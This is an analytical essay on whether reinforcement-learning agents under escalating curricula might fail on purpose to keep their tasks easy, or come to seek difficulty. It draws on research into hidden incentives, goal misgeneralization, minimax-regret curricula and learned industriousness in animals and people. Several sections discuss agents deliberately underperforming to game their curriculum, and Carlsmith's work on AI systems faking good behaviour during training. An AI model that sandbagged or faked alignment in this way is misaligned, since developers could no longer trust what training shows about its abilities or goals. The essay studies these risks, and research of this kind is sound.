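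The salespeople remember last month and will collect next month's pay, whereas the ant has no memory of earlier episodes, and the update after each episode takes no account of the next. If training did make an agent farsighted, both the arithmetic and the economic evidence indicate that farsightedness alone would give it a reason to keep its targets low.

### When a short-sighted learner acts on the future

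A learner may still take later episodes into account even if its update has no term for them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested when learners meant to optimise only for the present start to optimise for the future too. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a learner's inputs that its own behaviour causes, such as when a news recommender drives away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The paper did not study curricula, but a curriculum fits the definition because a policy that succeeds changes the tasks it will face.

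They distinguish three claims about an incentive. It is *present* if the behaviour would raise performance. It is *revealed* to a learner that, given enough capacity and experience, would learn the behaviour more often than chance. It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. In the 100-episode example, an incentive to fail on purpose is present, but ordinary updates should not reveal it to the learner.

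Their two "unit tests" are deliberately tiny, so that a learner is likely to pursue any incentive that its training reveals. In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best prediction at any one step is zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number makes the other perfectly predictable at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes the other number's variance from the loss later, so it reduces the total loss over time whenever that variance is noticeably larger than 0.25. The learner passes the test if it keeps predicting zero.

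The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. Its rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so only the current round's reward should count, and an agent passes if it mostly defects. In the curriculum example, failing on purpose corresponds to cooperating, because it sacrifices reward now for reward later.

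Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests. Gradient descent predicted values near zero, and REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues report that these algorithms almost never revealed the hidden incentive, as expected from the missing term in the derivation.

Adding *population-based training* changed the results. It trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The reward stayed the same and each learner still updated on the current step alone, but large populations often failed both tests, especially when replacements were frequent. Learners whose earlier choices had put them in a good position scored better, so population-based training copied them.

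A longer time horizon explains part of this. When Krueger and colleagues replaced the copying procedure with an outer learning rule that maximized reward over the last *T* steps, agents cooperated only if *T* was greater than 1. But population-based training produced cooperation even when it compared learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it also favors cooperators because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, and so tends to have a better reward when compared.

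Q-learning can exploit the same correlation without an outer loop. It keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. If each action followed past cooperation and past defection equally often, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, so the agent would defect. But an agent that has been cooperating for a while mostly gets the 0 from the bottom right of the table, and one that has been defecting mostly gets the −1/2 from the top left. The estimates can then become almost equal, and the agent may keep cooperating.

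Only 10 of 30 Q-learning agents mostly cooperated. Five of these runs make the effect look more common than it was, because agents in three of them cooperated 80–90% of the time. Krueger and colleagues had to start each agent in the cooperative state with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting, because agents without a special start of this kind always learned to defect. Where cooperation did appear, it was still present after 50,000 steps.

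### Removing the incentive by swapping environments

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called *context swapping*, which runs several learners in separate copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. If a learner gives up reward to improve its environment, the next occupant gets the benefit. In population-based training, this raises the next occupant's reward relative to the first learner's, so selection no longer favours giving up reward in this way.

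In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of the ordinary algorithms, except in small populations with very short intervals between comparisons. With ten learners and a comparison after every step, cooperation still reached as much as 20%. No Q-learning run with context swapping was mostly cooperative.

It did not work in a simulated news recommender that learns to predict clicks. In the simulation, showing readers an article increases their interest in its topic, and readers who like what they see become more likely to return. Over 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further and shifted the mix of readers faster. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy, which suggests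 that only fairly capable learners could exploit the incentive.

Context swapping did not noticeably reduce this shift, and it hampered learning when Krueger and colleagues used it without population-based training. They think the method is unsuitable here because the copies diverge. Once each copy has its own readers with their own interests, the best prediction in one is no longer the best in another.

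A curriculum would probably have the same problem. Swapping would give each agent goals suited to another agent's skill, so an agent that held back would make another agent's goals easier instead of its own. But a curriculum is meant to match tasks to the learner, and swapping would disrupt that match as soon as the agents' skills diverged.

The unit tests also suggest that an outer loop could affect how agents move through a curriculum, depending on how it ranks them. Suppose a developer runs the 100-episode curriculum with many agents and copies those with the most reward in the last block. This favours holding back, because an agent that has held back is still on easy goals and can earn 9.5, while an honest one is on hard goals and earns 4. If the developer instead copies the agents that do best on a fixed set of hard goals, selection favours those that moved up and practised. A developer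 who wants capable agents would more naturally choose this second ranking, though it favours progress through the curriculum only by selecting for skill.

### Where does an episode end?

The word "episode" can obscure this question because it has two meanings, which Carlsmith (2023) separates in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training. The *intuitive episode* is the natural-looking unit that developers call an episode, such as one game of chess. The *incentivized episode* is the span of time whose consequences training pressures the model to care about. It ends at the point after which the model can ignore everything without training pushing against this.

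Carlsmith uses a variant of the prisoner's dilemma in which, each day, an agent can take 1 for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent. He cites Krueger and colleagues for the finding that plain policy gradients learn to take the 1, although giving is worth ten times as much over many days and one might expect training to reinforce it. As he understands it, these algorithms strengthen the actions that did better within a day, but give no credit to whatever made the day a good one.

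He admits he is somewhat confused about the details. If an agent can't tell easy tasks from hard ones, and is updated according to how much its reward exceeded expectations, then whatever it did when the tasks were easy might get extra credit, at least at first. Some training methods prevent this better than others. DAPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same problem, so an answer gets no extra credit because its problem was easy. A method that measured rewards against one average for all tasks would lack this built-in protection, and a tester would have to check whether episodes on easy tasks were skewing the updates.

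Outer loops can lengthen the incentivized episode. In one of Carlsmith's examples, 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, learning as they go, and the developers keep the agent that does best in the last game. This selection favours agents that give up reward in earlier games if doing so helps them in the last one. Carlsmith notes that it may be much weaker than the pressure from direct updates. He recommends examining and testing each training process before assuming that the named episode is the incentivized one.

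### Memory across attempts

Some designers lengthen the episode on purpose by giving the agent a memory that lasts through several attempts at a task. DeepMind's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes one such agent, AdA, trained in simulated 3D worlds under an escalating curriculum. In one task, AdA has to hold a black cube, which it must first create by bringing the right pair of objects together. Bringing the wrong pair together destroys objects AdA needs, and the rules are hidden from it.

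Each AdA episode has one to six *trials* at the same task. The agent keeps its memory when the world resets between trials, and the learning rule counts reward from later trials when it updates behaviour in earlier ones. AdA therefore has an incentive to give up reward in an early trial and experiment instead, if what it finds out brings in more reward later. It did learn to explore first and then refine its solution.

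But the reward AdA can gain in this way comes from a fixed task. It earns reward on every frame in which its current goal is met. Every trial in an episode has the same goal and rules, so success in the first trial does not make the second one harder. The curriculum selects new tasks between episodes, after the agent's memory has been wiped.

One of AdA's two curriculum methods gives the agent even less opportunity to learn to change the difficulty of its future tasks. Before admitting a task to training, the method runs the agent on it ten times, checks that the scores are neither too good nor too uniform, and compares them with those of a policy that does nothing. The learning rule receives none of this experience, so if the agent happened to do badly in these runs, it might get easier tasks later, but the update would never reinforce what it had done. AdA was also trained without population-based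 training, which earlier work of this kind had used.

Other memory-based methods have similar limits. RL² (Duan and colleagues, 2016), which AdA builds on, also learns to maximize reward over several attempts at a task. For *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), Laskin, Wang and colleagues recorded the full training histories of ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms, each working on a single task, and trained a network to predict the next action from the history so far. The trained network gets better over successive attempts at a new task without any change to its weights. In one environment, the task is to find an invisible spot in a dark room, and the agent learns where it is only from the reward.

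This network operates across many episodes, but its training loss measures only how well it predicts the recorded actions, not how much reward it earns. If a recorded algorithm had deliberately performed worse to keep its tasks easy, or had sought out hard ones, the network could have learned to imitate that, but histories of one fixed task contain no examples of either. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) still collects its data by running an algorithm on each task separately. *METTA* (2026) reports a memory-based agent that adapts over successive episodes, even to families of robotic tasks absent from its training.

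This would change if a designer made the agent's memory span the whole curriculum. Suppose the 100 episodes of the earlier example were trials in one long episode, with a single memory and a learning rule that counted all the rewards. The update would then include the term that the ordinary update leaves out. An agent that failed twice per block would earn 76 instead of 45.5, and ordinary training could reinforce the habit. A designer who wanted the agent to aim higher would have to give larger rewards for hard goals or reward progress directly.

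Carlsmith adds that training can produce goals that reach beyond the incentivized episode, even though it applies no pressure there. An agent trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes might learn to want as many coins as possible over all time, since both goals could earn the same reward in training. If an agent in a curriculum similarly came to care about its lifetime number of successes, it would have the same reason as the factory manager to keep its targets low. To seek promotion in the 100-episode example, it would have to value a hard success nearly twice as much as an easy one. Both earn the same reward, so it could value them differently only if it had picked up a proxy goal in training.

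## Could an agent come to value difficulty because it accompanied reward?

When several behaviours earn the same reward, incentives don't determine which one an agent will learn. The ant, for example, would lose no reward in training if it learned to keep walking past its target. A policy could likewise learn to seek difficulty without being rewarded for it, if seeking difficulty accompanied success in training.

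Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, made a general argument against assuming that an agent trained with rewards will come to want reward. In his view, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and those are mostly about the task. An agent rewarded for putting trash in a bin becomes better at noticing trash and more inclined to pick it up.

Turner imagines an agent that gets a reward if and only if it reaches a goal, which is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. By the same logic, if the reward were always behind the hardest door to open, training would select for opening the hardest door as strongly as for getting the reward. But it would also select for opening the heaviest door, or the one farthest from the entrance, if those descriptions fitted every rewarded door. The argument shows how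 an agent could learn to seek difficulty, but gives no reason to expect this over the alternatives.

Turner briefly considers an agent trained on a broad curriculum of solving mazes and writing sonnets. Both tasks reinforce computations that help with both, while only the mazes reinforce maze-solving tricks. He is thinking of computations about reward, but computations about challenge might also be common to many tasks. He adds that such training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the tasks. He later limited the essay's scope to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly without building a model of the environment. This limit is blurry, because such methods can train a network that learns to plan internally.

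### Agents that learned the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experiments on this problem in deep reinforcement learning. In a video game called CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Move right" had been a *proxy goal*, meaning that it led to the same behaviour as "get the coin" throughout training. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

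A variation on this test resembles the ant walking past its target. In training, episodes had always ended at the coin by the end wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. It did so even though the *critic*, a second network in the training algorithm that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimate just before the wall. This shows that a policy can learn to move in a direction when its designers intended it to reach a particular place. It doesn't show ambition, since the agent had no training on what to do beyond the wall.

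Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the reward during training but not later. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the proxy, but the researchers expect this to be more likely when the proxy relies on simpler features than the intended goal, or when the agent encounters it more often.

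An escalating curriculum is well suited to meeting the first condition, because its purpose is to produce robust skills. But greater skill does not protect against a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans using a learned world model and a systematically biased reward model. Improving the world model can make the agent's behavior worse, because it then plans more competently toward the wrong goal.

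An agent can "value difficulty" without wanting anything in a human sense. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines its subject as cases where an agent in a new situation is capable of achieving the intended goal, but its behaviour fits a different one. The agent needs no internal representation of that other goal. In this sense, an agent values difficulty if its choices consistently fit the goal of finding harder tasks.

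### What "seek difficulty" would need

Reward can reinforce seeking difficulty only if the agent has some choice of difficulty within an episode and harder choices are associated with more reward.

The ant fails the first condition, since the generator sets its target. It could make an episode harder by taking a roundabout route, but it would earn slightly less for arriving late. A language model given a set mathematics problem is in the same position. Both may face harder tasks as training goes on, but neither chooses those tasks, so the learning rule has no such choice to reinforce.

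The second condition is also hard to meet, because harder tasks usually mean more failures. In the earlier example, the ant reached near points 95% of the time and far points 60% of the time. Reward would favour choosing a far point only if reaching it earned more than about 1.6 times (0.95/0.60) as much as reaching a near one.

An open-ended environment, in which the agent chooses what to attempt, can meet both conditions. For example, a crafting game might have ten kinds of tool, each requiring the one before it. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it makes each kind in an episode, and nothing for repeats. Once it has made the easy tools, only harder ones earn reward. An agent gets the maximum reward whether it always attempts the next harder tool or always attempts something it hasn't yet made. To tell which goal an agent has learned, a tester could offer an easy new tool and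 a hard new tool, with the same reward for each and time to make only one.

Difficulty also seems hard to learn as a proxy for reward. Whether a task is hard depends on the agent's own skill, which is not visible on the screen. A network could more easily learn some visible mark of hard tasks, such as distance or the number of parts in a tool. An agent that learned to prefer distant points would appear to seek difficulty, but it would keep choosing those points after mastering them. Its targets would keep escalating only if it tracked what it currently found hard.

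### When can a wrong goal survive training?

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when training can leave a proxy goal in place. They call each particular situation a *level*, written θ, such as one maze with its walls and objects in fixed positions. V^R(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π in that level under the true goal R. The policy's *regret* is its shortfall from the best possible return:

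G^R(π; θ) = max_π′ V^R(π′; θ) − V^R(π; θ)

A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. Training in such a level can never discourage pursuit of the proxy. A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy earns a true return more than C below the best possible. A share α of levels is distinguishing in training, and this share rises to β in later use. The dangerous case is when α is close to zero and β is close to one.

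The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which tries to maximize average return over a fixed mixture of levels. Real training is imperfect, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that it ends within some small margin ε of the best average. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

If α ≤ ε, some policy π is within ε of the best average return in training and optimal for the proxy goal in later use, yet V^R(π; Λ_deploy) < max_π′ V^R(π′; Λ_deploy) − βC

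Here Λ_deploy is the mixture of levels in later use. The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing one, so its average loss in training is at most α. If 1% of training levels are distinguishing, that loss is at most 0.01. If 90% of later levels are distinguishing and C is 0.5, its average loss in later use is more than 0.45. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists and could count as nearly optimal in training. Whether training produces it depends on what the network learns most readily.

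The second theorem concerns *minimax expected regret*. An adversary chooses whatever mixture of levels gives the policy the most regret, and training looks for the policy whose worst case is smallest:

min_π max_Λ G^R(π; Λ)

Any policy within ε of this minimum satisfies

V^R(π; Λ_deploy) ≥ max_π′ V^R(π′; Λ_deploy) − ε

for every mixture of levels that the adversary could have chosen. In this setting the policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy could in principle be optimal everywhere, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε in every mixture, including the one it meets later. If the policy can't see everything relevant about its level, some regret may be unavoidable and the guarantee weakens.

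The theorems also apply to an ant that chooses its own target. Suppose that in 99% of levels only the far point gives a reward, while in the other 1% both points give a reward of 1 and the ant can see this. Always choosing the far point reduces the ant's return by 0.35 in the rare levels but by only 0.0035 on average, a loss that ordinary training could easily leave uncorrected. An adversary that seeks out levels with high regret would concentrate on the rare levels until the ant stopped choosing difficulty for its own sake.

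The guarantee doesn't cover preferences that don reduce reward. If the ant reaches both points equally often and earns the same reward at each, always picking the one that looks harder produces no regret for the adversary to exploit. The adversary also can't correct a tendency to walk past the target if every level ends when the ant arrives. For the adversary to correct a behaviour, the set of possible levels must include some in which that behaviour loses reward.

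Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that once designers find distinguishing levels, they can train the agent in them, and that the reward is reliable there. The second assumption may fail in unusual situations that the designers didn't consider when they wrote the reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) suggests future work that uses minimax regret when the correlation between the reward and what designers want is uncertain.

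### Three mazes

To test the theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse in mazes on a 13-by-13 grid. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and then evaluated the mouse in distinguishing levels.

| Maze | What earns reward | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that fixed sampling needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reaching the cheese | Going to the top-left corner, where the cheese usually is | About 10% |
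| Cheese on a Dish | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the dish, which usually holds the cheese | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Opening chests, each of which uses up a key | Collecting keys | About 10% |

*Fixed sampling*, usually called domain randomization, draws every batch of levels from the same mixture. At shares below those in the table, the mouse did well in ordinary levels but pursued the proxy in levels where the two goals differed. In the dish maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues made the proxy easier to learn by giving the network six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's. When the network received one copy of each, all methods were somewhat robust even if levels that distinguished the goals were rare, which supports the expectation that agents favour proxies with prominent features.

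They compared fixed sampling with two regret-based curricula. Prioritized level replay stores 4,096 levels, estimates the mouse's regret in each, and trains on those with the highest estimates. ACCEL also makes random changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall, and keeps the variants with high regret. In the main experiments, ACCEL could copy distinguishing levels this way but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

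Each curriculum also needs an estimate of the best possible return. The practical method uses the best return the mouse has ever achieved in the level. For comparison, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also calculated the true maximum with a maze-solving program, but no such solver would be available for most real tasks.

In the corner maze, every regret-based method led the mouse to the cheese when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with even fewer. ACCEL with the exact maximum was robust in all three mazes at every share above zero. When there were no distinguishing levels, a curriculum that could only select or copy levels had none to use, but a version of ACCEL whose edits could create them still succeeded.

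Longer training was only a partial substitute for regret-based methods. In the dish maze with 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents trained with fixed sampling gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. With fewer such levels, even 1.5 billion steps of fixed sampling did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

These curricula work by finding mistakes the agent could avoid, rather than by making tasks as hard as possible. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that regret is low in easy levels, because the agent already succeeds, and in impossible levels, because even the best policy fails. Regret is highest in levels that are challenging but solvable.

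Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an adversary that chose the levels where the mouse earned least. In the corner maze, about 80% of the levels it stored had cheese the mouse could not reach, compared with about 18% of levels in the ordinary mixture. Mice trained this way performed badly even in ordinary levels.

### Too many keys

The Keys and Chests experiment comes closest to testing whether an agent stops once it has enough. In the original version from Langosco and colleagues, the training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes held twice as many keys as chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests. At test, it made detours to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory display in a corner of the screen.

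Abdel Sadek and colleagues used 3 keys and 10 chests in most training mazes, and 10 keys and 3 chests at test. An agent can open at most three chests in either kind of maze, for a maximum reward of 3, and in a typical training maze it needs every key to do so. An agent trying to "collect every key" would therefore behave much like one trying to "collect as many keys as you can use" during training. At test, three keys are enough for the second goal, but an agent with the first would also go after the seven useless ones.

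Gathering those extra keys reduces the agent's reward mainly because of the time limit. The learning rule discounts reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a 20-step detour makes the next chest worth only about 2% less. But an episode lasts at most 128 steps, and an agent still gathering keys when time runs out gets no reward for the chests it has not opened.

To check that low returns came from hoarding, Abdel Sadek and colleagues recorded how many keys the mouse carried on average. An average above three suggests the mouse collected too many, because no test maze has more than three chests. The average rose where returns fell, as expected if hoarding was the cause. They acknowledge that the proxy is harder to define here than in the other mazes, because a brief detour for a second key can be the quickest way to open two chests.

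This is a failure to satiate, and it arose with fixed sampling and a bounded reward, without an escalating curriculum. Keys were nearly always scarce in training, so the agent rarely had a chance to learn that another key could be useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest another reason, that collecting keys is an easier goal to learn because agents come across keys more often than they open chests.

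The hoarding is not evidence of the other forms of an escalating drive. Neither experiment let agents choose between easier and harder keys, or tested whether they would set themselves ever larger targets. The agents collected what was in the maze, and a policy of walking toward any visible key would produce the same behavior.

A curriculum can reduce or worsen hoarding, depending on which levels it selects. A designer might raise the difficulty by making keys scarcer as the agent improves, which would give the agent even less experience of having enough keys. A curriculum that responds to regret should instead show the hoarding agent more mazes with spare keys. ACCEL did this successfully when it had the exact maximum return.

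With the practical estimate, ACCEL did worse than fixed sampling. An agent preoccupied with keys rarely achieves a high return where chests are scarce, so its best result so far can underestimate what was possible. For example, suppose it has never opened more than one chest in a maze with ten keys. Its estimated regret is then close to zero, although its real regret is about 2. Now suppose that in a maze with ten chests it once opened three and currently averages two. Its estimated regret there is about 1. The curriculum would keep the second maze and discard the first, which could have corrected the hoarding. Researchers are still working on better estimates of regret, and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) is one recent attempt.

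### Goals left over from earlier stages

The maze experiments compare different mixtures of levels, but a curriculum also has an order, and earlier stages can leave lasting preferences. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents on a second object. Finally, they put each agent in mazes with two objects and let it go to either. None of the 108 had faced such a choice in training.

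The agents nevertheless had fairly consistent preferences. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and these scores predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. An agent can thus acquire a preference between objects without having chosen between them, as long as it has to recognize its target by sight. If hard tasks always had some visible mark, such an agent might come to prefer that mark even though its designers had always set its tasks. The ant is less likely to form such a preference because it receives its target as coordinates.

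Features of the first object kept some of their value after the second stage, even when they no longer brought reward. A feature that appeared in both stages became more attractive than if it had appeared only in the second, and it limited how much value the new feature acquired.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the rewarded object's value to a fixed level. Suppose that level is 1, all features start at 0, and an object's features share any increase equally. Training on a red diamond gives 0.5 to "red" and 0.5 to "diamond". A red cross then starts at 0.5, so training on it adds only 0.5. "Red" rises to 0.75 and "cross" gets 0.25, half of what it would have gotten from training on red crosses alone.

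If "hard" were a feature of this kind, a curriculum could build up its value. Suppose every stage rewards reaching a hard object with a different shape. The value of "hard" would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875, while each new shape would gain less value than the last. A preference for hard objects could form this way without extra reward for difficulty. But the network would have to recognize difficulty across different tasks, and Brown and Young studied only colours and shapes.

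The same model also suggests that an agent could stay attached to earlier, easier goals. After the two stages with red objects, the red diamond is worth 1.25 and the red cross only 1, so the agent would prefer the object it had trained on first. If the diamond had been the easy target and the cross the hard one, the agent would go back to the easy one. Order may not matter much in practice, since a version of the model that ignored it predicted the agents' choices nearly as well. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with one type of network and at most two stages, and did not vary how hard the objects were to reach. Their results therefore don't show whether a longer escalating curriculum would strengthen a general preference for hard targets or preserve a preference for the easy ones it began with.

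## Do people and animals rewarded for rising effort come to seek it?

Unlike Brown and Young, psychologists have directly varied the difficulty of tasks given to rats, children and adults. They typically reward one group for hard work and another for easy work, then measure how long each group persists at a new task or which of two tasks it chooses.

### How effort could gain value

According to the *law of least effort*, an animal that can get the same reward in two ways gradually learns to choose the one that takes less effort. Rats generally take the shorter of two runways and press the lighter of two levers. In *Learned Industriousness*, Eisenberger (1992) reviewed decades of experiments, many of them his own, to explain why some individuals nevertheless work much harder than others of equal ability.

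Eisenberger explains this by conditioning. If a sound regularly comes before food, the sound itself becomes rewarding to a rat, and psychologists call it a *secondary reinforcer*. He proposes that the sensation of effort can become one too. He assumes that pressing a heavy lever and solving a hard sum produce similar sensations, so reward for one kind of work makes other kinds less unpleasant. Reward for easy work, by contrast, lowers the value of high effort.

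A made-up example shows what this theory predicts. Suppose that, for a rat, the effort of pressing a heavy lever offsets the value of 1.5 food pellets, and the effort of pressing a light one offsets 0.2. The heavy lever yields two pellets and the light one yields one. The rat's net gain is 0.5 from the heavy lever and 0.8 from the light one, so it presses the light one. If training halves both offsets, the gains become 1.25 and 0.9, and the rat switches to the heavy lever. But if each lever yielded one pellet, the trained rat's gains would be 0.25 and 0.9, and it would go back to the light lever.

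Eisenberger accepts that an animal rewarded for high performance would still prefer the less strenuous of two tasks that yield the same reward. His theory therefore describes a greater willingness to work hard for rewards. An animal that sought difficulty for its own sake would choose the harder task even when the rewards were equal.

### Rats, schoolchildren and pigeons

Eisenberger and his colleagues gave rats a choice between two pellets for pressing a lever hard and one pellet for pressing a lever lightly. The rats were then put in a runway, where one group had to make five round trips for each pellet and another group only one. Two other groups got free pellets at the same intervals, to separate the effect of the work from the effect of the food. When the rats returned to the levers, only those that had run five trips per pellet chose the high-force option more often than before. The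 change lasted through all 12 test sessions.

Second- and third-graders behaved similarly. They first chose between copying nonsense words for a larger payment and taking a smaller payment without working. Over the next several days, some earned money for high performance at counting objects, remembering pictures and matching shapes, while others earned money for low performance. Afterwards, only the high-performance group chose copying more often than before.

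The animals and children might have learned a rule that hard work is rewarded. Eisenberger doubts this is the whole explanation, because both groups already knew exactly what each option required and what reward it gave. Greater confidence doesn't explain the children's choices well either, since all of them had managed the copying before the training began. But in both experiments the harder option gave a larger reward, so neither tested whether the trained group would choose hard work when the rewards were equal.

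Other experiments measured persistence. Students who had solved complex anagrams later spent longer on unsolvable perceptual problems than students who had solved simple ones. A comparison group had the same sequence of successes and failures as the complex-anagram group, but succeeded only on simple anagrams and failed on impossible ones. These students also gave up sooner, so the number of successes can't explain the difference. The complex-anagram group seems to have persisted because its hard work had led to success. This isn't resistance to satiation, though, because the students never solved the perceptual problems.

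Longer and more varied training had stronger effects. Rats that had to gnaw their daily food through wire mesh for 27 days later kept running longer in a runway without reward than rats that ate from the cage floor, but nine days of gnawing had no such effect. Students who trained on anagrams, mathematics and perceptual problems later wrote longer and better essays than students who did the same amount of training on only one of these tasks. The effect also depended on context. Students wrote more for an experimenter who had previously demanded a lot of work than for one who had demanded little.

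These experiments compare high requirements with low ones and don't test whether a rising requirement has a separate effect. Eisenberger mentions reviews by Deci and Ryan suggesting that rewarding people for progressively better performance leaves their interest in a task intact, whereas rewarding them merely for completing it can reduce that interest. But preserving people's interest in a task is a much weaker effect than making them want harder ones.

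A related effect in pigeons has proved hard to reproduce. Clement and colleagues reported in 2000 that pigeons preferred a signal for food if they had worked harder to reach it. The Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarizes behavioural research, reprints the abstract of a paper reporting six failed attempts to replicate this. In those attempts, pigeons pecked either once or 20 to 40 times before a signal appeared, and on average they were mostly indifferent between the signals. Similarly, Eisenberger describes rats that showed no preference for a food box they had reached by climbing a slope. These results count against the idea that hard work generally makes whatever accompanies it more attractive, but they don't contradict the lever experiment, because they concern the value of what follows effort. Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman (2025) note that effort has also had varied effects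 on how much people value an outcome.

### Harder sums for no extra pay

Clay, Mlynski and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor*, tested whether people would choose more effort when it no longer brought a reward. They ran one laboratory experiment with 121 participants and five online experiments with 1,457.

In the laboratory, participants watched a series of letters and pressed a key whenever a letter matched the one shown one, two or three places earlier. They did 15 blocks of this task and received between 1 and 60 cents after each. The program set the difficulty of the blocks. For the experimental group, the easiest blocks paid 1–5 cents and the hardest 40–60. The exact amount depended mainly on how strongly the participant's heart was contracting, a physiological sign of effort. The control group received random amounts from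 the same ranges.

Participants then solved 50 addition problems and could choose among five levels of difficulty. They knew they would get no money or feedback, and the experimenter had told them no one could see their screen. The experimental group chose an average level of 3.10 and the control group 2.87, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.029) after adjusting for how good participants thought they were at mathematics, but fell just short without the adjustment (*p* = 0.055). At any given level, the two groups solved the problems equally well, so the experimental group doesn't seem to have picked hard problems and then stopped trying.

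Online, the experimenters couldn't measure heartbeats, so pay in the experimental group depended only on the difficulty of the block. The results varied:

| Online experiment | Participants | Difference in chosen difficulty (standard deviations) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 228 | 0.23 | 0.083 |
| 2b | 255 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| 2c | 241 | 0.29 | 0.026 |
| 2d | 233 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 2e | 500 | 0.29 | 0.001 |
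| All five combined | 1,457 | 0.22 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.33) | below 0.0001 |

Only two of the five experiments found a significant effect on their own, but each of the first four had fewer participants than the 296 that Clay and colleagues calculated they needed. The combined result is good evidence for a small effect. If choices follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.22 means that a random member of the experimental group would choose harder problems than a random member of the control group about 56% of the time.

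The control group could have done the easiest sums throughout, but in the laboratory its members chose sums almost two levels harder on average. They presumably had their own reasons, such as pride or boredom with sums like 1 + 3 + 2 + 1. The training raised the average level by about another quarter of a level.

The choices also did not keep climbing. In the curve Clay and colleagues fitted to the laboratory data, the experimental group's chosen level rose by about 0.7 until roughly the 30th problem, then lost nearly half of that gain. The control group followed a similar course at a lower level. Online, the gap between the groups widened with time because the control group's choices fell more sharply. Fatigue may have hidden some continuing desire for harder tasks, but we would expect the choices to keep rising if each hard task increased that desire.

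It is less clear what the participants had learned. Clay and colleagues point out that participants may have come to enjoy effort, or that effort may have become a cue for reward and so energized them even though they didn't enjoy it. *Training Willpower* gives the second explanation for learned industriousness, in which the feeling of effort raises the expectation of a large reward. That would fit this experiment, since harder blocks had paid more. Clay and colleagues also can't rule out that participants had formed a brief habit of picking whatever looked demanding.

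Later studies give mixed evidence. *Monitoring-Based Rewards Enhance Both Learning Performance and Metacognitive Monitoring Accuracy* describes a more direct method, paying people for the difficulty of the tasks they choose instead of how well they perform. *Need for cognition moderates the relief of avoiding cognitive effort* cites recent evidence that rewarding people for choosing effortful actions makes them choose such actions more often. In its own results, however, people who enjoy thinking felt less relief at avoiding effort but still felt some, which suggests that they still find effort unpleasant.

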